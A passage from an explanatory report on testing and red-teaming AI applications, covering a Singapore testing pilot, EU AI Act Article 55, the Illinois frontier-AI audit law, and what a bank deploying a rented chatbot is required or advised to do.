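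The participants rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to check for harmful content in applications open to the public. They mostly used test data written for the specific application, and many added red-teaming or simulations of unusual situations. No participant had suitable test data at the start, so people and AI had to create it. The bank should therefore budget for writing its own prompts about joint accounts and fraud.

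More participants were interested in accuracy and robustness, compliance with rules specific to the use, and content safety than in other topics. These concerns include failures that happen without an attack, such as a chatbot misstating a fee to an honest customer.

Human review and language-model judges were the two most popular ways to assess results. The AI Verify Foundation recommends calibrating the model judges against people and checking an application's intermediate steps as well as its final output. If the bank sees only a leaked balance, it can't tell whether the lookup tool returned the wrong record or the filter failed to catch the leak. According to Singapore's Economic Development Board (EDB), the organisers found human experts essential at every stage, from designing tests to interpreting results.

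The pilot shows what 17 organisations found practical, but it didn't compare how many failures different methods catch. Of the 17 applications, 12 were for internal use and 12 had a person in the loop, so they may have faced fewer attackers than a public chatbot. The AI Verify Foundation wants to develop a market for outside testing, which gives it a reason to present such testing favourably.

### What the law requires of model developers

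As of late 2026, the main legal duties to test models fall on a few developers. The EU AI Act's *Article 55*, which took effect on 2 August 2025, covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. These are models whose advanced capabilities could, for example, seriously affect public health or security across the EU. Their developers must evaluate them, and conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. The tests must follow standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, but the article does not specify a number of attempts or a maximum failure rate.

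The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a model can fall into this category by matching or exceeding the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Commission's guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The EU also has a code of practice that developers can sign to help demonstrate compliance. Signatories to its *Safety and Security Chapter* (European Commission, 2025) recognise the importance of continuously assessing whether their mitigations work, so a single test before release wouldn't be enough. The chapter applies to developers of models with systemic risk, not to companies that build AI systems with those models.

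Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls Illinois the first US state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Senate Bill 315) requires them for developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. These developers must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later, so no audit is due yet. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires independent audits.

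The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. These rules remove some conflicts of interest, but the company under review still chooses and pays its auditor, as it does under AIUC-1.

The audit is also a compliance review, not a red-team exercise. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describes any material deviations, and assesses internal controls. The law requires a published framework that describes, among other things, how the developer uses outside parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. An auditor could therefore find that a developer had complied without attacking the model.

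An organisation has good reason to keep red-teaming separate from auditing. Feffer and Sinha cite an earlier warning that people may share less about possible vulnerabilities if they treat red-teaming as an audit. A developer's engineers may be more open with testers helping them find problems than with an auditor whose findings the company will publish on its website.

### What is left for companies that use models

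The bank rents its model, so Article 55 doesn't require it to red-team the chatbot. The Illinois audit requirement doesn't apply either, however large the bank's revenue, because the bank hasn't trained a frontier model. The Illinois law also concerns catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Few of the failures on the bank's heat map would cause nearly that much harm.

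The bank must still obey other laws, including those on banking and data protection, and a leak could break them even if the bank had tested thoroughly. If the bank builds its system on a general-purpose model and believes the model's developer has broken Articles 53 to 55, which include the testing duty, it can complain to the European Commission.

Most guidance aimed at companies like the bank, including NIST's framework, is voluntary. *OWASP Red Teaming*, Sauter's guide on Promptfoo's blog, draws on the framework's advice about the expertise a red team needs. Singapore has turned the lessons of its pilot into a Testing Starter Kit. In *Opening Keynote by SMS Tan Kiat How at ATxSummit Day 2*, Tan presented the kit as a way for businesses to start testing on their own terms and at their own pace.

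Private arrangements can be stricter than any of this. AIUC-1, for instance, requires quarterly tests by outside experts. When the bank rents a model, it could also demand, for example, advance notice of updates and access to the developer's test results.
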